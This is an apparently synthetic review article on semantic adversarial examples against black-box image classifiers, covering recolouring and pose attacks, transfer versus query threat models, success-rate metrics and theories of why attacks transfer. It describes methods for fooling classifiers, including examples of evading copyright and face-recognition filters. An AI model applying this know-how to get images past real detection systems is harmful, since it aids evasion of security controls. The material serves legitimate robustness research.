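# Semantic adversarial examples against black-box image classifiers: how well they transfer and where they fail

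## What semantic adversarial examples are and how black-box success is measured

A semantic adversarial example is an image altered in a property people can name, such as its colours, an object's pose, a facial expression or a texture, so that an image classifier mislabels it although its true class stays the same. An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a picture's pixels and returns a label such as "dog" or "stop sign", often with a score for each possible label. Research on fooling such networks goes back to 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too faint for a person to see could alter a network's output, according to *SoK*, a survey of what attackers know (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024). *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) named a different kind of image, in which the change can be large and obvious as long as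 the object remains recognisable.

A classifier is called "black-box" when the attacker cannot inspect its inner workings. This case matters for security because companies that sell classification as a service rarely publish how their classifiers work. Black-box success rates are hard to compare, because the term covers attackers with very different powers and because researchers divide the number of successes by different totals.

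### One photograph, two attacks

Take a photograph of a dog in front of a painted wall, which a classifier labels "dog". One attacker leaves the scene alone and adds faint noise. Choosing the noise well takes the classifier's gradient: a list with one number for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the classifier's error grows as that value rises. Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, compared three attacks of this type, of which the simplest is the fast gradient sign method:

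x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here x is the photograph, y its true label, J the error and ∇ₓJ the gradient. The formula keeps only the sign of each number in the gradient, so every pixel value moves by the same amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the error. With an ε of a few units on the usual scale from 0 to 255, most people would take the result for the original. This is a bounded pixel attack, which limits the change to each pixel, or to the image as a whole, to a fixed small amount.

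The other attacker repaints the wall green and does not touch the dog. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) observe in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing attacked images on human viewers, that people accept a wall in almost any colour but a person or a sky in only a few. ColorFool, a 2020 attack by Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, exploits that tolerance. According to *Natural Color Fool* (2022), which presents a later attack of the same family, ColorFool treats sky, water, plants and humans as sensitive, recolours the other regions freely and relies on repeated random trials. Repainting a wall can shift thousands of pixel values by a hundred units or more, so no small ε would allow it. Distance in pixel values is also a poor guide to what people notice. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out that viewers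 barely see the difference when a picture moves by a single pixel, yet for most images the change is large by all the usual pixel measures.

If the classifier now returns "cat" for either picture, that picture is an adversarial example, an input an attacker designed to make the classifier err. The repainted one is a semantic adversarial example, produced by an unrestricted attack, meaning one that sets no limit on pixel differences.

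Computing a classifier's gradient requires its parameters, the numbers set by training. An attacker who has them has "white-box" access. In the black-box setting, the attacker has neither the parameters nor the gradients, so they commonly craft the image using a surrogate, a different classifier they fully control, and then show it to the target, the classifier they want to fool. This method works for colour changes as well as noise. For example, *Natural Color Fool* draws colours from a library of colour distributions and adjusts them using a surrogate's gradient.

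### The definition and its disputed condition

Hosseini and Poovendran look for an image x* that people see as the same object as the original x but that the classifier labels differently. Formally, Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and F(x*) ≠ F(x), where Ω is human vision and F is the classifier. They preferred smooth, natural-looking results, but the two conditions allow noticeable changes. They also describe clean images that the classifier gets wrong as adversarial examples "with zero perturbation". Their formula excludes these images, since an unchanged image gives F(x*) = F(x). The images qualify only if error is measured against the true label, and an attack's success rate can then include mistakes the classifier makes without any attack.

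Fazlija and colleagues close this gap in a definition of the unrestricted adversarial example. They start from an image x that has exactly one correct label c and that the model f already classifies correctly, so that f(x) = c. A transformation that is not defined by a pixel bound turns x into x′. The result qualifies under three conditions:

1. Human annotators most often give x′ the same label that they most often give x.
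2. The model's label for x′ differs from that human label.
3. |E[R_H(x′)] − E[R_H(x)]| ≤ Δ, where R_H is a human rating of how modified an image looks, E is the average, and Δ is a tolerance, which they set at 0.2.

The starting assumptions matter as much as the conditions. Without them, an attacker could submit an unchanged photograph that the model already mislabels, or push the model from one valid label to another on a picture that shows both a dog and a sofa. The standard for the third condition is the source of the original images, not an ideal of photographic quality. Many pictures in ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs used in most of these experiments, are old, coarse and oddly lit, so an attacked image with the same quirks can pass. The test is still demanding, and all six attacks that Fazlija and colleagues showed to human raters failed it.

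Whether that condition belongs in the definition depends on what the attacker wants. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who have not paid, and who must evade a program that recognises copyrighted video. The viewers want the stream to get through, so they will tolerate odd cropping or an added border as long as they can follow the fight. The attacker has to preserve the content but does not have to hide the tampering. The same is true of someone trying to get a compromising picture of a victim past an automatic filter. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker needed changes that no one could distinguish from the original, and they found no compelling case. Subtlety often helped by giving the attacker deniability or delaying discovery, but it was never necessary.

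Their argument does not fully rule out the third condition, because Fazlija and colleagues ask raters only whether an image looks modified, and it need not be indistinguishable from the original. Gilmer and colleagues call a similar kind of input "non-suspicious", and they did find plausible cases where an attacker would need one, such as banned visitors trying to get past a face-recognition camera while guards watch for anything strange. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's framework accommodates both views. They describe each situation by a "distinguisher", a function that represents the attacked system's detection and is meant to separate attacked images from ordinary ones. A guard counts as a distinguisher, but an audience that wants to see the pirated match hardly does. It therefore makes sense to define a semantic adversarial example as an image that keeps its true label but is misclassified, and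 to measure natural appearance separately, since its importance depends on the attacker.

### Three attackers under one name

The most restricted black-box attacker never queries the target before the attack. Petrov and Hospedales call this "one-shot" transfer, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum call it "no-box". *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, gives the example of a malware author who has no way to test a file against the victim's scanner. In this kind of transfer attack, the attacker can run as many steps as time allows on one surrogate, or on several at once, but must then submit an image without having tested it on the target. If the image fails, the attacker learns nothing that would help fix it. Success depends on how closely the surrogate's class boundaries resemble the target's near the image.

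In a query attack, the attacker sends many images to the target and uses each answer to choose the next image. Suya and colleagues sort these attacks by what the target returns: only the top label, scores for the few most likely labels, or scores for every label. With scores, an attacker can estimate the hidden gradient by making small changes to the image and seeing how the scores change, or can use random search instead. Withholding the scores protects the target less than one might expect. When Suya and colleagues allowed 100,000 queries per attack, an existing method that used only labels mostly outperformed their own method, which also used the top score. In practice, the main constraint on a query attacker is the number of queries, which may be limited by rate limits, fees or the risk of arousing suspicion.

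The hue-and-saturation shift of Hosseini and Poovendran is a query attack in this sense, although it needs neither gradients nor scores. Their program shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image by random amounts, submits the result to the target, and repeats this up to 1,000 times until the label changes. The resulting success rate cannot be used as a transfer rate. Suppose that each random shift had an independent 1% chance of fooling the target. A single attempt would then succeed on about 1% of images, and 1,000 attempts would succeed on more than 99.99%. Attempts on the same image are not independent, so repetition raises the real success rate by less than this example suggests.

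Other papers use "black-box" for an attacker who does not know the target's architecture but does know its data. *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the attacker has the training data, knows its type (human faces, say), or has closely related data. An attacker with the training data can train a surrogate on the same images as the target. The attacker can also use those images to train a generative model, a network that produces each image from a short list of numbers called its latent code. The attacker can then look for numbers in the code that control a single nameable feature, such as a smile or the thickness of a pen stroke.

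An attacker's knowledge of the data is independent of permission to query. Suya and colleagues classify the overlap between the attacker's data and the target's as none, partial or complete, and they find that transfer attacks mostly assume complete overlap. An experimenter who downloads two networks trained on ImageNet and attacks one through the other implicitly gives the attacker the target's training data. A real attacker is more likely to have many roughly similar pictures, and the survey found no published attack for that situation. Suya and colleagues cite evidence that attacks are much less effective without overlap, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude from their comparison that information about the training data or training process can make transfer attacks almost as effective as attacks with knowledge of the target model. Transfer rates between ImageNet classifiers therefore likely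 overstate how well an attacker would do against a proprietary system trained on unknown images.

### "Semantic features" and semantic edits

The word "semantic" also appears in the titles of papers about bounded pixel attacks. Luo, Ge and Wang (2025), in *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*, use it for the coarse content of a picture, which is carried by low spatial frequencies, as opposed to textures and edges. Their method scrambles copies of an image, measures which of the surrogate's internal features matter most to its decision, and computes noise that disrupts those features while staying within ε at every pixel. Jeong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency*, train a network to produce such noise and encourage its early layers to preserve the outline of the object. A final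 step clips the output to the same kind of bound. In both papers "semantic" describes something inside a network, and a person looking at the pictures could not name any property that had changed.

Some attacks are harder to classify as semantic. *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, and alters the latent code partway through that process. The attack is unrestricted, meaning that it has no pixel bound, and the paper refers to semantically plausible manipulation. Yet the method also penalises visible departures from the original, and nothing in it ensures that the change can be named, for example as "greener" or "smiling". Attacks of this type belong to the subject because they escape the pixel bound, but they are weaker evidence about nameable edits than a recoloured wall is.

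### Counting successes

Most of these experiments are untargeted, which means that any wrong label counts as a success. (In a targeted attack the classifier must return one particular wrong label.) Even so, two common success rates differ in their denominator. Let D be all the test images, C those that the target labels correctly before the attack, and I those that it already gets wrong. With y for the true label and x′ for the attacked image:

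attack success rate on correct images = |{x in C : f(x′) ≠ y}| / |C|

error rate on all images = |{x in D : f(x′) ≠ y}| / |D|

Jeong and colleagues use "attack success rate" only for the measure with C as the denominator. Pan and colleagues use the same name for rates calculated over all images, including those misclassified before the attack. Another measure, the fooling rate, is the share of all images whose predicted label changes, whether or not either label is correct. The Accidental Correction Rate, which Jeong and colleagues introduced, is the share of images in I that the attack happens to correct. Their examples show how the measures differ; the row in which a wrong answer persists was added here.

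| True label | Label before → after attack | Success rate on correct images | Error rate on all images | Fooling rate | Accidental Correction Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat → cat | failure | not an error | no change | left out |
| cat | cat → dog | success | error | change | left out |
| van | truck → bus | left out | error | change | not corrected |
| van | truck → truck | left out | error | no change | not corrected |
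| pelagic cormorant | albatross → pelagic cormorant | left out | not an error | change | corrected |

A single equation connects the columns. Let e be the clean error, E the error on all images after the attack, s the success rate on correct images and r the Accidental Correction Rate. Errors after the attack are the correct answers that it spoiled plus the wrong answers that it failed to mend:

E = (1 − e)s + e(1 − r), and therefore s = (E − e(1 − r)) / (1 − e)

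Jeong and colleagues ran an existing bounded pixel attack against a network that had undergone adversarial training, which uses adversarial images to make a network resist them. The network labelled 76.33% of clean images correctly. The attack made 14.95% of those correct labels wrong and accidentally corrected 15.30% of the wrong ones, which gives an accuracy of 76.33 × 0.8505 + 23.67 × 0.153 = 68.54%, the value they report. Calculating the success rate only from the fall in accuracy, from 76.33% to 68.54%, would give 10.2% instead of 14.95% and miss almost a third of the attack's successes.

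Transfer studies usually use the ImageNet-compatible dataset, which has 1,000 images labeled with the categories that ImageNet classifiers use. One percentage point is therefore ten images, and a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about three points either way, though comparisons of two attacks on the same images can be more precise. Partly for this reason, Jeong and colleagues object to small subsets and test on a full validation set.

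Pan and colleagues use the 1,000 images, and one of their results shows why the denominator matters. They attack Mixer-L/16, a network made of simple fully connected layers, using ResNet-50, a convolutional network, as the surrogate. Mixer-L/16 mislabels 23.5% of the clean images and 58.4% of the attacked ones. (The caption calls these numbers accuracy, but they must be error rates, because otherwise the same row would put ResNet-50's accuracy on clean photographs at 7.3%.) If every clean error persists, the attack caused 349 new errors among the 765 images that Mixer-L/16 had classified correctly, a success rate of 45.6%.

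That figure is a minimum, because each accidental correction offsets one spoiled answer, so a positive r can only raise s. If r were 15%, about the rate Jeong and colleagues measured in a quite different experiment, s would be 50.2%. Pan and colleagues do not give r alongside these figures, so the true value of s is unknown.

The correction can also change how two targets compare. Images from the same attack and surrogate raise the error of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, from 3.0% to 62.2%, only slightly above Mixer-L/16's 58.4%. On the images that each network classified correctly before the attack, again with r at zero, the error rates are 61.0% for ConvNeXt and 45.6% for Mixer-L/16.

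An experimenter can avoid the problem by choosing the images beforehand. Petrov and Hospedales kept 496 pictures that all five of their classifiers had labelled correctly with at least 98% confidence, so that any later error came from the attack. These pictures are unusually easy to classify, so an attack may do worse on them than on ordinary ones.

A success rate is misleading, whichever denominator it uses, if the edits have changed what the pictures show. Suya and colleagues note that evaluations of black-box attacks assume the attacked image keeps its true label. This is safe for noise of a few units per pixel, but an unrestricted attack can turn a 7 into something that both people and the classifier read as a 1. The scoring program then counts the classifier's reasonable answer as a success for the attacker. Checking for this takes human annotators, as the first condition of Fazlija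 and colleagues implies, and a success rate computed from the original labels alone may include such cases.

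## Theories of why a semantic change fools an unseen classifier

A transfer attack succeeds only when the surrogate and the target, two separately trained networks, both misclassify the same altered image, so they must have something in common. Four theories propose different common factors: the direction of their gradients, the cues they rely on, the gaps in their training data, or their response to broad changes as opposed to fine noise. Most of the evidence comes from bounded pixel attacks and does not always apply to semantic edits such as repainting a wall.

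### Aligned gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, measure transfer by the target's loss, or error, on the attacked image. For a small change δ to an image x,

L_t(x + δ) ≈ L_t(x) + δ · g_t

Here L_t is the target's loss, g_t is its gradient at x, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The attacker cannot see g_t and follows the surrogate's gradient g_s instead. A step of length d in that direction is δ = d g_s / ‖g_s‖, where ‖ ‖ denotes length. Substituting it gives

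rise in the target's loss ≈ d (g_s · g_t) / ‖g_s‖ = d ‖g_t‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if the step makes the target more accurate. A surrogate identical to the target would have a cosine of 1, so cos θ is the share of the white-box gain that survives the transfer. The other factor, ‖g_t‖, depends on the target alone. A target with a steep loss is easier to attack through any surrogate.

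To test this, Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using 5,900 images for each target and a different 5,900 for each surrogate. Pairs with a higher cosine also had a higher ratio of transfer error to white-box error, a statistically significant correlation. A second experiment, on Android malware, confirmed the main findings. But these classifiers were small, and the neural networks for the digits had only two hidden layers of 50 units each.

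Demontis and colleagues did not study semantic edits, but the chain rule extends their argument. Suppose an edit has k adjustable attributes, such as a hue shift and a saturation shift (k = 2), and let P be the table of rates at which each pixel value changes as each attribute changes. The target's gradient with respect to the attributes is then Pᵀg_t, and the surrogate's is Pᵀg_s. For a step of length d, now measured in units of the attributes,

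rise in the target's loss ≈ d ‖Pᵀg_t‖ cos θ_k

where θ_k is the angle between the two attribute gradients.

When an attack varies only a few attributes, two directions can have a large cosine by chance. The squared cosines between any direction and k perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/k, and the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√k, ignoring the sign. That is about 0.71 for k = 2 and 0.0026 for the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image. An attacker who can adjust only hue and saturation therefore loses little by guessing a direction, although half of all guesses point the wrong way. Someone adding noise pixel by pixel has almost no chance of guessing well, so they need a surrogate.

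An edit with a high cosine can still fail, because ‖Pᵀg_t‖ may be tiny. If the k attributes were arbitrary perpendicular directions in pixel space, they would typically capture only √(k/150,528) of the gradient's length. Multiplying this by the typical cosine of 1/√k gives 0.0026 again, so the apparent advantage disappears. A semantic edit can beat random noise only if networks are unusually sensitive to the attribute or if the edit is much larger.

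Semantic edits are often much larger than added noise. In an image with 150,528 pixel values, noise that moves every value by 16 units covers a distance of about 6,200 (16 × √150,528). Repainting half the picture by 100 units covers about 27,400, more than four times as far. The linear approximation becomes unreliable at that distance because it leaves out the curvature of the loss. The leading curvature term grows with the square of the distance, so here it would be almost 20 times as large. The edit may also follow a curved path. Hue is an angle, so a full turn restores the original photograph, but the approximation predicts a loss that keeps rising.

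Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) observed this breakdown in ImageNet networks in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*. They moved a photograph of an anemone fish against the gradient of VGG-16, a convolutional network, which should have made the correct label more secure. Instead, the photograph lost its correct label after much less distortion than it did in a random direction. They attribute this to the gradient changing direction sharply as the distortion grows.

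The same experiments raise a more basic problem for the explanation. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of five ImageNet networks were almost at right angles to each other for most images. Yet when they optimised images to fool one network, another network mislabelled between 61% and 95% of them. They started with 100 photographs that all five networks had labelled correctly, and the typical change was about 23 units per pixel value.

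A cosine of 0.05 is small, but it is about 19 times the chance level for images of this size, and a steep target gradient could turn it into a real rise in loss. This makes the two findings easier to reconcile. Liu and colleagues also found that the boundaries around the correct label lined up well across the networks, even though the gradients at the original photograph did not. For large changes, the overall shape of the regions inside these boundaries may therefore matter more than local alignment.

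If aligned gradients explain transfer, the cosine between the surrogate's and the target's attribute gradients should predict which surrogates work best for small edits, and it should predict this less accurately as the edits grow. With only two or three attributes, following the surrogate's gradient should also do little better than guessing.

### Shared features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks transfer their mistakes because they learn the same cues from similar data. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it goes with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst permitted change:

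useful: E[y f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

robustly useful: E[min over δ in Δ(x) of y f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

E is the average over images, and Δ(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make. A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is predictive but fragile. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it does not penalize a network for using such features.

Ilyas and colleagues experimented only with small pixel changes, but their definition of a non-robust feature allows any set Δ(x) of changes to an image x. Yellow is a useful cue for recognising a lemon. Faint noise barely affects this cue, but it becomes fragile if Δ(x) includes changes of hue. Networks trained on ordinary photographs of lemons are all likely to have learned it, so a recoloured lemon could mislead all of them.

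The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether fragile features carry real information. The researchers added faint noise to each training image until a standard network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled the image with that class. A fixed rule chose the new class, so all images from one original class got the same new label, which was wrong for their visible content. A new network trained only on these images still classified 43.7% of unmodified test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Chance is 10%, and a network trained on the original data reached 95.3%. The noise must have contained patterns that also help to classify ordinary photographs.

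To connect this to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues used ResNet-50 to produce a training set of this kind and trained five architectures on it. ResNet-50's adversarial images more often fooled the architectures that learned more from the set. Shared features would produce this result, though five architectures are few for a correlation. Ilyas and colleagues also cite Nakkiran, who built adversarial perturbations that do not transfer and found that a network could not learn a good classifier from them. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that fragile features cause every adversarial example.

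An explanation that works for faint noise may not extend to changes in colour that people can name. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) makes that extension more plausible by arguing that fragile features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones. If so, there may be no sharp divide between the cues that noise disturbs and the cues that a person would recognise, though this would not show that a particular colour edit transfers.

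If networks rely on the same cue, changing it should often make them agree on a wrong label as well as miss the right one. For example, they might all label a green lemon a lime. The evidence from pixel attacks is mixed. When Liu and colleagues changed the anemone fish image along VGG-16's gradient, all three ResNets they tested first mislabelled it as "orange". However, when they optimised images on one surrogate to produce a chosen wrong label, other networks returned that label for at most 4% of the images. When they used four surrogates at once, the fifth network returned the chosen label for between 11% and 46% of the images, although the changes to the images were also larger. Networks seem far more likely to all miss the correct label than to agree on the same wrong one.

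Retraining is a stronger test. If networks learn from images in which colour no longer predicts the class, colour attacks should weaken even when the architecture stays the same.

### Shared gaps in the training data

People easily recognise a blue lemon or an upside-down bus, but few photographs show either. Training sets of ordinary photographs therefore contain few such images, and a network's labels for them depend on how it happens to extrapolate. An edit that produces such an image might fool many networks at once. The attacker could choose the edit without gradients by making a good guess about what the training data lack.

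Hosseini and Poovendran's hue-and-saturation shift fits this account because it relies on random trials. But their program repeatedly queries the target, so its success does not show that two networks fail on the same picture. The experiments with unusual poses in the next section are a more direct test.

Liu and colleagues' results give mixed support to the idea that changed images fool classifiers because such images are rare in training data. Far from the original photograph, the networks they compared gave different wrong labels, even among the ResNets, as one would expect if each network extrapolated in its own way. But random noise transferred much worse than changes based on gradients. Photographs covered in heavy random noise are presumably rare in training data too, so rarity alone cannot be enough to fool a classifier.

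The explanation based on gaps in the training data overlaps with the one based on shared features, since a network can rely on yellow to recognise lemons because its training data included so few blue ones. The two explanations make different predictions when a property is rare in the training data but unrelated to the class. If the training photographs contain hardly any purple walls and no class is associated with purple, painting the wall behind a dog purple should cause errors under the gap explanation. It should not under the shared-features explanation, because it disturbs no learned cue. The gap explanation also predicts more errors for colours and poses that are rarer in the training data, and fewer errors after such images are added.

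### Low-frequency structure

Spatial frequency describes how quickly an image varies from one pixel to the next. Repainting a wall is mostly a low-frequency change, because nearby pixels change in similar ways. Adversarial noise can raise one pixel's value and lower its neighbor's, so its effect may depend on how a network filters, resizes or divides the picture.

Averaging pixels largely cancels independent changes but preserves a uniform one. Many vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, use patches of 16 × 16 pixels. If each of the 256 pixels in a patch independently moves up or down by 16 units, the patch's average typically moves by only about one unit. If every pixel moves up by 16, the average also moves up by 16. Networks apply learned filters rather than plain averages, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests why a broad change may reach very different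 architectures in much the same form.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of bounded pixel attacks, shows how much the architecture can matter for noise. One attack, made on ResNet-50 in ten small steps, had a success rate of 36.5% on VGG-16, another convolutional network, but only 7.5% on the vision transformer ViT. These rates count every wrong answer, so they may include images the models already misclassified before the attack. Weaker gradient alignment or fewer shared features could also explain the gap. The benchmark did not test broad edits, so it cannot show that they depend less on the architecture.

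A broad change can also reach every network intact without fooling any of them. Slightly brightening a photograph, for example, alters every patch but need not change the predicted label. Being low-frequency may help a harmful edit transfer, but it does not explain why the edit is harmful.

If this explanation is right, the coarse part of an edit should keep more of its effect than the fine part when each is tested separately on a target with a different architecture. A later section covers a related ablation that Pan and colleagues ran on their diffusion-model attack. Changes of lighting or wall colour should also transfer better than changes to fine texture.

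### A theory that splits the classifier in two

Chen and Liu, in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, prove results about transfer for an idealised family of classifiers. They make three main assumptions. Natural images lie on a manifold, a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, like a sheet of paper in a room. The classes are at least 2λ apart, and the attacker moves an image by less than λ. Finally, both surrogate and target are the product of two functions:

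f(x) = b(x) m(x)

The sign of f gives the label, A or B. The first function, b, is the "semantic classifier". It compares the image's distances to A′ and B′, the sets of images that the network has learned to associate with each class:

b(x) = [dist(x, B′) − dist(x, A′)] / [dist(x, B′) + dist(x, A′)]

The second, m, is the "concentration multiplier". It depends on how far the image lies from G, the network's learned approximation of where natural images are:

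m(x) = [r − dist(x, G)] / [r + dist(x, G)]

The multiplier m(x) equals 1 on G, falls to zero at distance r, and is negative beyond that. Suppose b(x) = 0.8, which indicates class A, but the image is 3r from G. Then m(x) = −0.5 and f(x) = −0.4, so the classifier outputs B even though its semantic part still indicates A.

The central theorem concerns a surrogate and a target with the same multiplier, built around the true manifold. For a natural image in one of the surrogate's learned sets, the permitted change is too small to reverse the sign of the surrogate's semantic part, b, so if the surrogate's label flips, the multiplier must have become negative. The target has the same multiplier, and its semantic part cannot change sign either, so its label also flips. The argument holds even if the surrogate mislabelled the original image. Chen and Liu use it to explain an earlier finding by Papernot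 and colleagues that inaccurate surrogates can still produce transferable attacks. But the result depends mainly on the shared multiplier, which the theory assumes without explaining how two networks would come to learn it.

Chen and Liu also suggest why transfer rates stay low. An attacked image may need to be more than r away from the manifold, but where the manifold curves tightly, moving away from one part can bring the image closer to another. As a result, some images have no successful attack within the permitted distance.

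The link to real networks is weaker. Chen and Liu prove that neural networks can approximate these products as closely as one likes, but for these approximations they guarantee only that the attack reduces the target's confidence, not that it changes the label. Their only experiment trained a two-layer network on two clusters of points on a plane in three-dimensional space. The network's score fell as points moved away from the plane, as the theory requires, but the experiment did not test a transfer attack. The supplement to an earlier version of *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks* argued that experiments were unnecessary for judging an explanatory model.

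The theory explains little about semantic edits that stay close to natural images. It assumes that the target labels essentially every natural image correctly, so an edit that produces an image from the natural distribution cannot fool the target. An edit can still land on a part of the manifold where no natural images occur, but Chen and Liu show that a classifier has no adversarial examples on the manifold if its learned sets cover both classes. If the sets are incomplete, they show that the potentially transferable examples lie mostly in or near the natural images that the surrogate's learned sets leave out. They interpret this region as information missing from the training data, which gives the gap explanation some formal support. A strongly recoloured picture may well lie off the manifold, where the main theorem applies, but it may also have moved by more than λ, in which case none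 of these proofs covers it.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

All four explanations describe what the surrogate and target have in common, but an attacker who optimises an image on one surrogate also exploits that surrogate's peculiarities. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the ten-step attack fooled its own surrogate, ResNet-50, 99.6% of the time and VGG-16 36.5% of the time. A one-step version with the same pixel limit fooled ResNet-50 only 49.2% of the time but VGG-16 54.6%, and it also did better than the ten-step attack on the six other undefended targets.

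Demontis and colleagues trace this effect to the shape of the surrogate's loss. A complex model's loss can have many small peaks that would move if the model were trained on a different sample of the same data. An optimiser may stop at one of these peaks, where the image does not fool another classifier. In their tests on digits, simpler surrogates with smoother losses transferred better on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the surrogate training data. Liu and colleagues found an example in VGG-16, which had a small hole of wrong labels inside the region of correct ones around the anemone fish. The other networks had no such hole, so an adversarial image from inside it would not transfer to them.

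Semantic edits can also exploit peculiarities of the surrogate that the unseen classifier doesn't share. An optimiser has fewer of these to exploit when it can adjust only two attributes than when it can adjust a long latent code. But even random trials select for them if the attacker keeps whichever image fools the surrogate. Suppose that 1% of colour shifts fool both classifiers and 3% fool only the surrogate. A long enough search will find a shift that fools the surrogate, but the first one it finds will transfer only a quarter of the time.

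Attackers can reduce this overfitting. When Liu and colleagues optimised images on four networks together, a fifth network labelled at most 6% of them correctly, although the changes were smaller than in their attacks on one network. In the benchmark, an attack that searches for a broad region of high loss instead of a narrow peak kept its success rate at 99.9% on ResNet-50 and reached 87.8% on VGG-16. Overfitting therefore limits a particular method of attack more than transfer in general.

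### The predictions side by side

More than one explanation can apply to the same edit. An experiment can distinguish between them only if it varies the surrogate, the training data, the type of edit and the amount of optimisation separately.

| Explanation | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned gradients | For small edits, surrogates with a higher cosine transfer better. The link weakens as edits grow. | The cosine does not predict transfer even for small edits. |
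| Shared features | Networks trained on similar data often give the same wrong label. Breaking the link between colour and class in training weakens colour attacks. | Colour attacks work just as well after such retraining. |
| Gaps in training data | Rare colours and poses cause errors in many networks without any optimisation, even if the property says nothing about the class. | Rare and common variants cause equally many errors. |
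| Low-frequency structure | The coarse part of an edit keeps more of its effect than the fine part when the architecture changes. | Both parts lose the same share of their effect. |
| Overfitting to the surrogate | Further optimisation on one surrogate raises success there while transfer stalls or falls. Using several surrogates narrows the gap. | Success on the surrogate and on unseen targets rises at the same rate. |

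## Experiments with changes of colour and pose

Testing these predictions requires changing one nameable property of an image and leaving the rest alone. Several groups did this with colour and pose between 2017 and 2022. A headline success rate combines the damage an edit does by itself with the gain from trying many edits and keeping the best. The classifiers attacked in these experiments are now old, but the results help to separate the two effects.

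### Random shifts of hue and saturation

Fazlija and colleagues call the hue-and-saturation shift SemAdv and describe it as the first unrestricted attack based on colour. It represents each pixel by its hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (colourfulness) and value (the largest of the red, green and blue components, a rough measure of brightness). It shifts hue and saturation at random but never changes value. The first try shifts only the hue, and each later try allows a wider range of saturation shifts, so the search starts with images whose colourfulness is nearly normal.

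Hosseini and Poovendran attacked VGG16 on CIFAR-10. With up to 1,000 tries per image, the network's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first try fooled it on just over 14% of images. They did not test transfer to a second network.

### Why the number of tries matters

For independent tries that each fool the target with probability p, as in the earlier example of repeated shifts, at least one of n succeeds with probability

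1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a 1% chance of success (p = 0.01), at least one of 300 independent tries succeeds about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), compared with 1% for a single image chosen without querying the classifier.

Repeated tries help less on real images because the classifier is much easier to fool on some images than on others. If p is 0.02 for half the images and zero for the rest, one try still succeeds on 1% of images overall, but 300 tries succeed on only about 50%. The true success rate is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ over all images, which cannot exceed the formula's value at the average p.

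*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) provides the numbers to check this. The researchers rotated images by up to 30° and shifted them by up to about 10% of the image size. They measured accuracy after one random try, after the worst of ten random tries, and after a search through all 775 combinations of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles. The fourth column below shows what the formula gives for the single-try results if every image is assumed to be equally fragile.

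| Dataset | Unmodified | One random try | Ten tries, by formula | Ten tries, measured | All 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.3% | 94.2% | 55% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 0.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 1.0% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

On ImageNet, ten tries against ResNet-50 should have reduced accuracy to 1%, but it remained at 47.8%. Many photographs are classified correctly at every permitted rotation and shift, while a sizeable minority are misclassified at a fifth or more of the 775 positions. Converting a success rate at one number of tries into a rate at another therefore requires knowing how fragility varies between images.

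The same experiments test the prediction that gradients help little when an edit has only two or three adjustable attributes. Engstrom and colleagues gave one attacker full access to the target and let it follow the gradient for 200 steps. This reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 63.1%, almost exactly the same as after a single random try. On CIFAR-10 the attacker did slightly worse than a random try. It beat one random try only on MNIST, where ten random tries still did better. Engstrom and colleagues attribute these results to the loss, which has many low peaks and flat regions where the search gets stuck. Against this kind of edit, limiting queries gives a classifier substantial protection and hiding the gradient adds very little.

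### More selective ways to recolour

A uniform hue shift can turn faces green. Later attacks choose colours more carefully, and most of them use a surrogate to do so.

*ColorFool* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2020) first divides the picture into regions with a segmentation network. It works in the Lab colour space, which has one number for lightness, one running from green to red and one from blue to yellow, and it keeps lightness fixed. It leaves people unchanged, keeps the colours of vegetation, water and sky within natural ranges, and gives every other region a random colour. It scales the change on try n of N by n/N, so early tries alter the colours only slightly, and it stops as soon as the label changes.

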